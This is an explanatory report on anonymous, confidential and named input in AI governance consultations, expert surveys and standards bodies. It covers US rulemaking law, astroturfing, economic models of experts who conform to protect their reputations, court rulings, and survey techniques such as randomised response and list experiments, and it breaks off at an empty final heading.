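# Anonymous and Attributed Input in AI Governance Consultations and Expert Surveys

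## What anonymous, confidential and attributed input mean

Governments invite comments on draft rules for artificial intelligence (AI), research groups ask machine-learning scientists when they expect some capability to arrive, and standards committees bring together engineers from rival firms to debate the wording of safety standards. Whoever runs such a process must decide which names to collect, which to publish and whether to check them. These choices affect who takes part, what people are willing to write and how much readers can rely on the result.

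A safety researcher at an AI company may want to respond to a government consultation on testing models before release because she believes her employer's tests are weaker than the draft rule assumes. If she signs her answer (attributed input), officials can weigh her experience and call her with questions, but her manager can read it too. If she leaves her name off (anonymous input), officials don't know whether she works at the company. If she signs but asks the agency to withhold her name (confidential input), she depends on the agency to keep it private. Her contract may limit her options further. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", and six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the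 US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. By 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

### Who knows, who is told and who has checked

People use "anonymous" for several different arrangements. In this report, the contributor is the person or organisation that gives input, and the organiser is the body that runs the process. The arrangements can differ in whether the organiser knows who the contributor is, whether the public finds out, and whether anyone has checked the contributor's identity.

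Within a single process, what the public can see about a contributor often differs from what the organiser holds. Most US federal agencies collect comments on proposed rules through Regulations.gov. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), instructs commenters to enter an email address and then tick a box to mark the comment as coming from an individual, from an organisation or as anonymous. Because the email address comes first, the system may still hold it for a comment that the public sees as anonymous.

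Websites also log their visitors. Officials at Regulations.gov told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had never connected their firewall logs to specific comments (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2019). Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs its own comment system, said that matching a comment to a visitor would be difficult but possible case by case. The text of a comment can also reveal its author. Few people could describe the inside of one company's testing programme, so a colleague who reads the researcher's unsigned comment may guess at once who wrote it. Working out who wrote a piece of input after the name has been removed is called re-identification.

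How much the public learns about a commenter depends on the organiser's posting policy. The US Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) accepts anonymous comments, but warns in *How We Handle Your Comments* that it will publish the first and last names of commenters who give them. Commenters may ask the FWS to withhold personal details, but it does not guarantee that it can.

Whether input is attributed is separate from whether it has been checked, and each check covers a particular claim, such as that a human submitted the input, that a person of this name exists, that she wrote the text, or that she works where she says she does. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic, which had refused to let the US government use its models to surveil US citizens or to run autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes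 the letter as saying that the organisers verified signatures and let signers stay anonymous. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, all from verified current employees and roughly half of them without a name. Readers could not identify the unnamed signers, but they had the organisers' word that each one worked at the company in question, which is more assurance than a signed comment on a federal website usually gives.

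Five terms cover the possible arrangements. Input is anonymous, in the strict sense, if nobody else knows who gave it, including the organiser. It is confidential if the organiser knows who gave it but does not disclose the name. It is unattributed if the list of participants is published but no statement is tied to a name. It is attributed if it appears with its author's name. It is verified if the organiser has checked that it comes from a real, eligible person or organisation, whether or not the organiser publishes the name.

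| Format | Does the organiser know the author? | What does the public see? | Has anyone checked? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | No | The text only | No | A comment on Regulations.gov under the name "Anonymous Anonymous" |
| Confidential | Yes | The text, or a summary of it | Sometimes | A comment whose author asks the FWS to withhold her name, where the agency does so |
| Unattributed | Yes | A list of participants, and separately what the group produced | Usually, through invitation or membership | A technical standard that lists its drafting group but not who wrote which clause |
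| Attributed | It has a name, which may be false | The text and the name | Often not | A comment that an agency posts with the name its author typed in |
| Verified | Enough to carry out the check | The name, or only the fact of the check | Yes | The February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees |

Both confidential and attributed input may be verified or unverified. A published name alone is weak evidence that the named person wrote the input.

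The best-known model for unattributed input is the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else took part. A workshop that publishes its guest list but does not attribute remarks is therefore using a looser version of the Rule.

### Consultations, surveys and standards committees

Public consultations produce the largest written record. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, accepts written comments from any interested party and then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Federal agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year on average, according to GAO. Staff sort the comments, identify duplicates and post the comments to the docket, the public file on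 the proposed rule. Subject specialists then read them, and the agency answers the main points when it publishes the final rule.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) describes how commenting on proposed rules, once a rather quiet, insider-dominated procedure, now draws large-scale participation, often through organised campaigns. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. A small number of dockets with very large, mobilised responses account for much of the growth, and the early figures are rough because agencies moved to the site gradually. Several agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), keep their comments on their own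 systems.

An agency can leave contributors' names off the public docket even when they signed their comments. According to GAO's follow-up on the recommendations in *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), the Fish and Wildlife Service now creates one public record for a set of duplicate comments, with a sample and the total number of commenters, while the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services posts every copy. Someone who signs a campaign's form letter may therefore be named on one agency's docket but only counted on another's.

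An expert survey team usually lists the people it counts as experts, such as researchers who have published at the main machine-learning conferences, and sends each of them a link. It publishes the answers as medians, percentages and charts, almost never with names. Some teams ask the same experts more than once and show them the group's answers in between, as in the Delphi method. Whether the answers are anonymous or only confidential depends on the type of link, which respondents may not notice. A personal link lets the team send reminders and block second responses, but it can leave a record connecting names to answers until somebody deletes it. An open link avoids that record, but the team can no longer tell whether a respondent was on its list or answered twice. Publishing the raw data can also make respondents identifiable, since job title, country and year of doctorate may together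 fit only one person.

Technical standards are written by committees whose members meet each other. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, national standards bodies appoint experts to a working group. The group drafts a text, and the national bodies comment and vote on successive versions. Everyone in the group can see who proposed a change and usually knows who employs them. The published standard's foreword names the committee but no individuals. The engineering association IEEE lists the working group's members at the front of its standards, but doesn't indicate who wrote which clause. For the safety researcher, this is nearly the reverse of a consultation. The public may never connect her with a particular sentence, but her competitors, possible future employers and perhaps her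 own colleagues hear her argue for it.

### The US rule on commenters' identity

According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), US agencies may ask commenters who they are, but the law does not require them to collect or verify identity information, and they must consider the substance of a comment rather than the commenter's identity.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, any interested party may comment on a proposed rule without giving a name, so agencies do not have to check names. They do have to respond to significant comments, which courts have described as those that raise relevant points and that, if true or if adopted, would require a change in the proposed rule. A court can overturn a rule because the agency ignored such a comment. An unsigned comment with a good argument therefore creates the same duty as a signed one. The number of comments carries no special legal weight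 either. Marcum and Paine point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, and the advice to commenters on Regulations.gov includes the reminder that "the comment process is not a vote".

In December 2018 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's comment form required a first name, last name and organisation, while the Environmental Protection Agency's had no field for a personal name. GAO found that all ten agencies it examined accepted anonymous comments in practice, whatever their forms required, because a commenter could type "Anonymous Anonymous", put a single letter in each required field or make up an address. FCC rules require a name and postal address, but the FCC accepted anonymous comments too. In 2003 it had also decided to keep rulemaking comments exempt from its ban on written misrepresentations, reasoning that disputes over truthfulness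 could discourage people from taking part.

A commenter's identity still has some influence on how officials read comments. Four of the ten agencies had internal guidance on identity for the analysis stage, which includes sorting comments by type of commenter, such as individuals and interest groups. Many AI consultations are requests for information or drafts of voluntary guidance rather than proposed rules, so the duty to answer significant comments does not apply to them in the same way.

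The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have agencies verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. An earlier version passed the House in May 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins, the bill's sponsor, and in July 2026 a committee voted 24 to 19 to advance an amended version, according to the bill tracker LegiScan. Agencies would not have to identify the person who submitted a comment, and the check would not establish who wrote it. If someone pastes in a chatbot's draft, a human has submitted it, but the comment would still meet the bill's definition of "computer-generated". Agencies would have to set a separate policy for such comments.

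### Astroturfing, false attribution and capture

Astroturfing is one of three abuses that come up repeatedly in arguments over identity. It is organised, sponsored input that its sponsors present as spontaneous public support. The campaign group Free Press cites a case that the New York Attorney General's office exposed in 2021, in which the broadband industry funded millions of comments to the FCC to create a false impression of opposition to net neutrality rules. Sponsorship alone is not astroturfing, so an advocacy group can openly ask its members to send a form letter without engaging in it.

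False attribution means filing input under the name of someone who did not write or approve it. Steven J. Balla and colleagues call such filings "malattributed comments" in *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report on US rulemaking, and treat them separately from mass comments and computer-generated ones. GAO's category of "false identity information" is wider, because it also includes placeholders such as "John Doe" and invented names such as "Mickey Mouse". Those are better understood as anonymous input, because nobody would take Mickey Mouse for the author and no real person's name has been misused. Filing under a real person's name is not rare. When GAO contacted people whose email addresses accompanied comments to ten agencies, between 5 and 30 per cent, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment.

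Capture describes a whole process rather than a single submission. A process is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to regulate or judge. This can happen without deception. A standards committee can publish every member's name and employer and still write the standard the largest companies wanted, because they could afford to send the most people. Capture is also hard to prove. Many of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that the standard will bind, so a heavy industry presence is not enough to show it.

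Identity checks can catch a stolen name, but they do much less against astroturfing by real people who agreed to sign. The missing fact there is who paid, so readers who worry about capture need to know employers and funders more than names.

An organiser choosing a format has to weigh four things. Candour is the degree to which contributors write what they actually believe, including what would annoy an employer or a funder. Status pressure is the pull to agree with senior, famous or powerful people, or to stay silent in front of them. Accountability is the ability of others to ask a contributor for evidence, notice her interests and remember what she said. Exposure to manipulation is how easily one person can pose as many, or as somebody else.

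## Why naming a speaker should change what is said and how it is weighed

Economists have modelled how publishing speakers' names changes what they say and how much weight readers give it, usually with fund managers, forecasters and policy advisers in mind. American judges have argued over when a government may require speakers to give their names.

### Experts who care how they look

Suppose officials ask a panel whether a proposed safety test for AI models is reliable. The consensus in the field is that "reliable" (answer A) has a probability of 0.6. One panellist has run private trials, which have a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and the result was "unreliable" (answer B). Either the test is unreliable and her trials are right, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or the test is reliable and her trials are wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. She should therefore give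 B a probability of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61.

If she gains only from being right, she reports B, because she expects B to be right 61 per cent of the time and A only 39 per cent. But if dissenting in public would harm her by more than that difference, about 0.22 of what a correct answer is worth to her, she reports A. Panellists whose trials favoured A report A anyway, so a named panel of people in her position is unanimous whatever its members found, and readers can learn nothing from its unanimity.

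An official who doesn't realise this can become nearly certain of A on no evidence. If ten panellists with independent trials all honestly reported A, the odds on A would rise to about 7,000 to 1, and an official who mistook ten silenced panellists for honest ones would reach the same odds. If the panel had reported honestly and split seven to three for B, the official's probability for B should have risen from 0.4 to about 0.95.

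A smaller penalty for dissent is enough to silence an expert when the consensus is firmer. If the field is evenly divided, the penalty would have to be 0.40. With the consensus at 0.65, a penalty of 0.11 is enough, and at 0.7 she is undecided.

The example simply assumes that dissent harms the speaker. Dissent could anger an employer or lose the speaker a grant, but economists have mostly studied a subtler deterrent, the wish to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, some managers are smart and some are not, none knows which they are, and smart managers tend to see the same evidence. A manager who contradicts the previous one therefore makes both look less able, so she has a reason to copy.

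Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that herding can occur even when smart people don't see the same evidence. In the symmetric version of the model, an expert who speaks first and cares only about looking able reports honestly as long as the prior probability of A lies between one minus her accuracy and her accuracy, which is 0.3 to 0.7 for an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time. A consensus of 0.6 is not enough to silence the panellist, so the 0.22 has to come from something else, such as her employer's displeasure.

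The second speaker is in a different position because she has heard the first answer. If the first panellist says A, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.78. If the second panellist's own trials point to B, they only bring it back to 0.6, so she also says A, as does everyone after her. She would do the same anonymously if she simply wanted to give her best guess. Collecting all the answers before showing any of them prevents this kind of herding, but the Delphi method does so only in its first round.

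Real experts also have stronger and weaker evidence, and many surveys ask them for probabilities. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, modelled an expert whose evidence varies in strength and an evaluator who later learns the truth and judges her ability by what she said. If the evaluator expected honest reports, the expert would have reasons to misstate the strength of her evidence. When one answer was already likely, she would overstate her evidence for it, because she would probably be right and a strong, correct claim would make her look able. When the question was open, she would give a more moderate report than her evidence supported. The evaluator anticipates this and disregards fine gradations. In equilibrium, the expert has at most two distinct messages available, so she can convey which way her evidence points but not how strong it is.

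An expert may be unable to say anything credible. In an example with two possible states of the world, no expert is credible once the prior probability of either state exceeds two-thirds, however good her reputation. An expert of middling expected ability can say something informative only when the prior is between about 0.493 and 0.507.

These figures depend on the set-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a variant of the model in which three messages remain possible. They also note that experts who know their own ability have a further incentive to exaggerate, and that informative reports are always possible if they know it perfectly. Naming experts could therefore push confident ones away from the consensus and unsure ones towards it.

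### Seeing the advice and seeing the outcome

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between a client learning what an adviser recommended and learning whether the recommendation turned out well. Prat's numerical example can be illustrated with two equally likely situations, danger and no danger. Half of advisers are weak and guess at random. The other half are strong and always recognise danger when it exists, but guess when it doesn't. An adviser who sees a warning sign therefore has a three in five chance of being strong, while one who sees nothing has a one in three chance.

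If the client can see the recommendation, every adviser wants to look like someone who saw a warning sign, so they all report danger and are right half the time. If the client can see only whether the advice proved right, each adviser does best by following her own evidence, and the advice is right five times in eight. Seeing the recommendations therefore leads to worse decisions, and because the reports are identical, the client can't learn from them which advisers are good.

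The same model also supports naming advisers under some conditions. If strong advisers also recognised safety correctly at least three times in four, all advisers would report honestly even when their recommendations were visible. The client would then get the same advice and learn more about who gave it. Openness does harm when one answer makes the adviser look much better than the other. In AI policy, which answer looks better may depend on the audience, since a warning of catastrophe could impress some readers and embarrass the speaker before others.

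Prat's remedy also requires the client to know whether each adviser was right, which rules out strictly anonymous input. Confidential input would work if the organiser recorded each expert's answers and later told readers how accurate she had been, without publishing the answers themselves.

In this model, fear of failure limits conformity, so conformity is worse when outcomes are slow to appear or never do. Prat's example is a health reform, whose provisions the public can see at once but whose effects take years. Forecasts of AI capabilities decades away have the same problem. Prat concludes that a decision should not become public before its consequences do, and notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. An organiser could apply this idea by publishing names after a delay.

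Recording whether experts turned out to be right can also backfire. Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, a client may be worse off for seeing the results of an expert's decisions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If her reputation depends on being right, she will say that it has none, although a government might sensibly act on a 20 per cent chance. For risks of this kind, organisers should ask for probabilities and reasons, not just a verdict.

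### Experts who fear looking biased

Readers of a named opinion judge the speaker's motives as well as her competence. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considered an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants but might be mistaken for someone with an agenda. In his example, a social scientist concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. She is not racist, but a racist would give the same advice, so giving it would make the policy-maker trust her less on later questions. If she expects to advise often and cares about the results, she may recommend affirmative action instead. The policy-maker understands this, so can no longer rely on her recommendation even when it is sincere.

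A company researcher who thinks a licensing rule for AI models would not improve safety is in a similar position. Lobbyists say the same, so she risks sounding like one if she objects. Being proved right would not fully protect her reputation, because in Morris's model advice that sounds biased lowers the adviser's reputation whatever the truth turns out to be. If the adviser in the model cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

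Morris also makes the strongest economic case for names. A biased adviser who wants people to trust her later has a reason to give less slanted advice now, and the decision-maker can learn from her record whether she is biased. Morris calls these the discipline effect and the sorting effect. Naming advisers can also discourage unbiased people from giving honest advice, and any of the three effects can be the largest. Anonymity protects the unbiased adviser but gives up both benefits. Concern for reputation does not always make people timid, however. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes conditions in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side to protect their reputations.

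Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, found a related trade-off in contributions to a public good. When others can see what each person does, fewer people free-ride, but people's behaviour reveals less about what they value. A consultation that publishes names might likewise get submissions that are more careful but a poorer guide to opinion.

### What a name is worth to the reader

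An official who has no idea whether a rule will work starts with even odds. If a commenter who is right 70 per cent of the time, and whom she knows to be independent, writes that it will work, her odds become 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70 per cent. This is because such a commenter is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to write this if it is true as if it is false.

Now suppose the comment is unsigned, and that half of unsigned commenters would praise the rule whether or not it works, because somebody organised or paid them. If the rule works, the chance that a random unsigned comment is favourable is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65. A favourable comment therefore multiplies the odds that the rule works by only 0.85 / 0.65 = 1.31, which raises the probability to about 57 per cent. The calculation has the same form as Morris's for an adviser who may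 be biased. The official would need slightly more than three such comments to match one from a commenter she knew to be independent, and only if each came from a separate person, since ten comments from one campaign count as one at most.

The discount applies only to comments the suspected sponsor would want. An unsigned comment that criticises the rule keeps its full weight of 2.33, because nobody in this example is paying for criticism. If the planted half were split evenly between the two sides, a comment in either direction would move the odds by a factor of 1.5.

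The same arithmetic applies to the silenced panel. Suppose that half of the named experts say A out of caution and the other half report honestly. A named expert's agreement with the consensus is worth 1.31, the same as the suspect unsigned comment, while her dissent is worth the full 2.33. So an organiser has to estimate what share of named contributors would hide their views and what share of unnamed ones would be planted. If the first share is larger, unnamed input is more informative, even though some of it is fake.

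A name is useful as evidence only for what it reveals, such as an employer that the rule would bind. The discount for anonymity is meant for testimony, where the reader relies on the writer's judgement or honesty. If an unsigned comment points out that an agency added up its cost estimate wrongly, anyone can check the sum, so the comment needs no discount.

Readers may also give a famous name too much weight. If the official treats a well-known professor as right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70, one comment multiplies her odds by 9 instead of 2.33. She would have done better with no name and a rough guess at the author's reliability. In a 1995 case on unsigned leaflets, the US Supreme Court similarly noted that law schools grade examinations blind and that assessments may be more reliable when the assessor doesn't know who the author is.

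### Protecting the speaker and informing the public

That case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), began on 27 April 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name and others only the words "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official who supported the tax told her that the unsigned ones broke state election law, but she came back the next evening with more. After the tax passed on the third attempt, the same official filed a complaint, and the state fined her $100. She died during the litigation, and her executor continued the case.

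The Court ruled for her by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that authors may stay anonymous because they fear economic or official retaliation or social ostracism, or simply want privacy, and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". He treated the name as part of what a writer may choose to include or leave out. Ohio had argued that voters needed the name to judge the message, but Stevens answered that the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader adds little. The state also had more direct laws against fraud and libel, and its ban covered leaflets that nobody had accused of being false.

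In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court approvingly quoted a New York judge who had argued that readers can see that a text is anonymous and judge it accordingly. This is the best reply to the claim that unsigned speech misleads, and the 1.31 calculation is one way to make that judgment. The reply is weaker when readers cannot tell that comments are part of a campaign, or when an official counts comments instead of reading them.

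In his dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an anonymous leaflet "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability" (Education Week, 1995). He also pointed out that every state except California had some form of the law that the majority was striking down (Scalia, 1995). His argument is stronger for organised interests than for McIntyre, and the majority allowed for this by distinguishing her leaflets from reports of campaign spending, which reveal less of a person's thoughts and help to expose corruption. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added in a concurrence that a state might, "in other, larger circumstances", require a speaker to disclose her interest by disclosing her identity. On that reasoning, a government could ask a large AI developer to put its name to its consultation response while letting the developer's employees write anonymously.

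Fifteen years later, in *Doe #1 v. Reed* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered people whose signatures had legal force. Opponents of a Washington State law that expanded the rights of domestic partners, including same-sex couples, had submitted a petition with more than 137,000 signatures to force a referendum. Two groups announced that they would post the signers' names online in searchable form. The signers objected, and the Court held that publishing the names on referendum petitions does not, in general, violate the First Amendment.

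The ruling is narrower than the principle people often draw from it. The state argued that disclosure protects the integrity of the process and tells voters who supports a petition. The Court relied entirely on the first reason, because public lists help catch forged, duplicate and mistaken signatures and make the process more accountable. It declined to address the second. It also left the lower courts to decide whether these signers faced threats serious enough to keep their names private. According to the New York Times, Justice Stevens suggested a demanding test that would require a significant threat of harassment that the police could not control.

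In a separate opinion, Scalia argued more broadly that standing up in public for one's political acts "fosters civic courage". John Stuart Mill had defended a similar view in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he opposed the secret ballot. Mill considered a vote a trust rather than a private possession because it gave the voter power over other people, who were therefore entitled to see how he used it. He expected voters who had to answer for their choices to be less likely to vote from selfish or class interest. He accepted secrecy where powerful people could coerce voters, but believed this danger was receding in Britain.

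Mill's exception for voters who can be coerced covers much of the case for anonymous input. A researcher whose employer can dismiss her, or sue her for breaching a confidentiality agreement, is closer to a tenant voting in front of his landlord than to an independent citizen. Secrecy also hinders bribery, since someone who buys a vote cannot check how it was cast. But a secret ballot works because officials verify each voter and count each vote once, and anonymous comments have neither safeguard.

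A consultation response also gives its author no direct power. It is closer to McIntyre's leaflet than to a petition signature, because officials are supposed to act on its reasons and not on how many people agree. But when an organiser reports that, say, 80 per cent of respondents supported a proposal, the responses work partly as votes, and the Court's reasons for checking petition signatures apply to them too.

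### Predictions that evidence can test

The models disagree about the size of these effects and sometimes about their direction, but they yield several predictions.

- Named and anonymous answers should differ most where one answer could anger an employer, a funder or the leaders of a field, and hardly at all on neutral questions. A gap of the same size on neutral questions would suggest that anonymity makes people careless, not frank.
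- Experts who hear earlier answers should agree with them more than experts who answer at the same moment. If hiding the names but keeping the order leaves the agreement intact, the order is to blame.
- Conformity should be strongest where nobody will know the right answer for years, and weaker where outcomes arrive soon. When central banks began to publish transcripts of their meetings, their committees should have shown less open dissent but also better preparation.
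- Some named experts should exaggerate, especially those who are sure of their own ability. More varied answers are therefore no proof of candour, and researchers need to check whether they are also more accurate.
- Planted comments should be most common where nobody checks contributors and where one side has money to spend. If auditors found that about half of the comments on a proposal were planted, officials should give the rest little weight too unless they can tell them apart.
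- Officials who read the same comment with and without its author's name should rate it differently. If the difference is larger than the author's record of accuracy justifies, the name has misled them.

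## Survey experiments on whether anonymity makes answers more candid

For about fifty years, survey researchers have randomly promised some people more privacy than others and compared their answers. Most of these experiments ask about private conduct, such as cheating or drug use. They usually compare anonymous with confidential input, or a strong promise of confidentiality with a weaker one, and neither group's names are made public. They therefore measure how frank people are with an organiser, but not how much more guarded they would be if their names appeared beside their answers.

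### Admissions that researchers could check

Surveys about misconduct usually can't distinguish an honest "no" from a lie. In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) surveyed 155 undergraduates and had independent information about cheating for 79 of them. Of the students who had cheated, 25 per cent admitted it when the questionnaire was confidential and 74 per cent when it was anonymous. Ong and Weiss also varied whether students read that a behaviour was common or rare, which made no difference.

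The gap of 49 points is very large, but the sample is small. Even if all 79 students had cheated, half in each group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 19 points either way, and wider if fewer had cheated. The two percentages also cover only students who cheated, so they don't show how many others wrongly reported cheating. Still, three-quarters of the cheaters in the confidential group did not admit it to researchers who had promised not to expose them.

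### What a promise of confidentiality adds

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, pooled the experiments that varied how strongly the organiser promised confidentiality. Stronger promises did not improve response in general, but they produced a small, statistically significant improvement when the questions were sensitive. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes this as an effect on response rates, and a higher response rate does not necessarily mean more truthful answers.

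Singer's 1993 review of the research, which Mayer summarises, concluded that assuring people of anonymity instead of confidentiality has modest effects, though one might expect larger ones because anonymity doesn't require people to trust anyone. The result for the cheating students is probably near the top of the range.

Emphasizing confidentiality can even make people less cooperative. In three experiments that Singer, Hippler and Schwarz reported in 1992, people were less willing to take part in a survey on harmless topics when the assurance of confidentiality was more elaborate. The researchers thought people took the assurance as a sign that embarrassing questions were coming. In a 1986 telephone survey by Frey, more people refused to give their income after the interviewer reminded them that their answers were confidential.

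Asking for identifying details has a clearer negative effect on response. The National Research Council's *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005) describes a 1992 experiment in which the US Census Bureau asked some households for Social Security numbers. Form returns fell by 3.4 per cent, and the share of forms with missing answers rose by 17 percentage points. Singer found in 1978 that asking for a signature also lowered response, and that people who refused to sign were more likely to skip individual questions.

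Many people don't believe promises of confidentiality. After the 2000 census, Gallup asked people whether census data were used to find illegal immigrants, to keep track of troublemakers or against the people who had answered. Among those who believed none of these, 86 per cent had mailed back their form, compared with 74 per cent of those who believed all three. Other differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. In a survey that Singer reported in 1984, better-educated people were more likely to think that a promise of confidentiality would make a difference, but also more likely to say that nothing guaranteed confidentiality.

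### Why more admissions are not always truer

Researchers who can't check answers often assume, with some justification, that the method that yields the most admissions is the most accurate. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, found that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including the design of the survey. They estimated that 30 to 70 per cent of people who test positive for drugs in clinical tests underreport their use.

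However, anonymity gives people less reason to take care as well as less reason to lie. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) covers three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes raised the number of students who reported undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate and led to more satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer without working out the right one. Students may take a questionnaire less seriously than professionals do, so the loss of effort could be smaller in an expert survey.

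Whether anonymity makes a survey's estimate more accurate depends partly on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 have done something embarrassing, a true rate of 5 per cent. Under confidentiality, half of them admit it and nobody else does, so the estimate is 2.5 per cent. Under anonymity, all 50 admit it, but 6 per cent of the other 950 carelessly tick the wrong box. Those 57 false admissions raise the estimate to 10.7 per cent, which is further from the true rate. If 500 people had done it, the true rate would be 50 per cent, and the same error rates would give estimates of 25 per cent under confidentiality and 53 per cent under anonymity, so anonymity would be far more accurate.

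Privacy can also change who replies. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) mailed a questionnaire about sexual assault and other traumas to 324 men who had served during the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One group received questionnaires with a visible code that could identify the respondent. For another group, the code appeared only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. A third group returned unmarked questionnaires and separately mailed a postcard to show that they had replied.

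Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6 to 33.3 per cent across the groups and were highest in the envelope group. They did not rise steadily with privacy, as they should have if privacy simply made people more honest. Response rates ranged from 56 to 63 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas paying $20 instead of $10 raised response from 53 to 68 per cent. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that privacy conditions may have less effect on honesty than on who replies, attracting people with more or fewer such experiences. Only about 65 men replied in each group, so the trial can't settle the matter. But when anonymous respondents to any survey sound more alarmed, one possible reason is that alarmed people were keener to answer.

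### Hiding the answer instead of the person

Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, protects respondents by making their answers ambiguous, so, unlike anonymity, it works even if the organiser knows who they are. Musch's *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* describes a version in which a coin toss or die roll determines which respondents say "yes" whatever the truth.

Suppose an organiser asks 1,000 employees of AI companies whether they have ever kept quiet about a safety problem for fear of the consequences.

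1. Each employee flips a coin where nobody else can see it.
2. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully.
3. The organiser counts the "yes" answers without learning how any coin fell.

Half the employees say "yes" because of the coin, and a share *p* of the other half say it because it is true, where *p* is the true share who have kept quiet. The total share who answer "yes" is therefore *y* = 1/2 + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1. If 600 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", then *y* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.2. The coin accounts for about 500 of the 600, and the remaining 100 came from the 500 or so employees who answered truthfully, which is one in five.

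Someone who got hold of the answers would learn little about any one employee. All 200 who had kept quiet would have said "yes", but so would 400 of the 800 who hadn't. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that she kept quiet from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. A "no" proves that she did not, which is harmless if only a "yes" could cause trouble. If both answers could cause trouble, the organiser can have employees roll a die and answer "yes" on a one, "no" on a six and truthfully on any other number. Then *y* = 1/6 + 2*p*/3. Each answer is deniable, but reveals more than a "yes" does in the coin version.

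The method is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 employees, the estimate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method would need six times as many people to match that precision. For a panel of 30 experts, the margin would be about 35 points, so the method is too imprecise to be useful for most expert groups.

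The coin method also fails if people ignore the coin. Some innocent respondents dislike saying "yes" to an accusation, even when told to. If 50 of the 500 employees whose coins landed heads said "no" anyway, the organiser would count 550 "yes" answers and estimate 10 per cent, half the true figure.

The list experiment, also called the item count technique, splits the sample at random into two equal groups. The first group sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the second sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Respondents report how many statements are true of them, but not which. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, the sensitive statement is true of about 20 per cent of respondents. The instructions are easier to follow than those for methods that use a coin toss, but a respondent in the second group who reports that all five statements are true, or none, still reveals her answer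 to the sensitive one.

The list experiment is also noisier. If each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, the margin of error with 1,000 people is about 13 points, twice that of the coin. A direct question may therefore be more accurate even when some people lie. In this example, lying would have to shift the direct estimate by more than about 6.5 points before the list had the smaller average error. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, examined this trade-off and pooled 30 years of list experiments to estimate how much people hide when asked directly. The amount hidden was often less than 10 percentage points, according to *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, a summary of the paper. A well-run direct question is therefore quite often the better choice.

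### Answers that may come from no person

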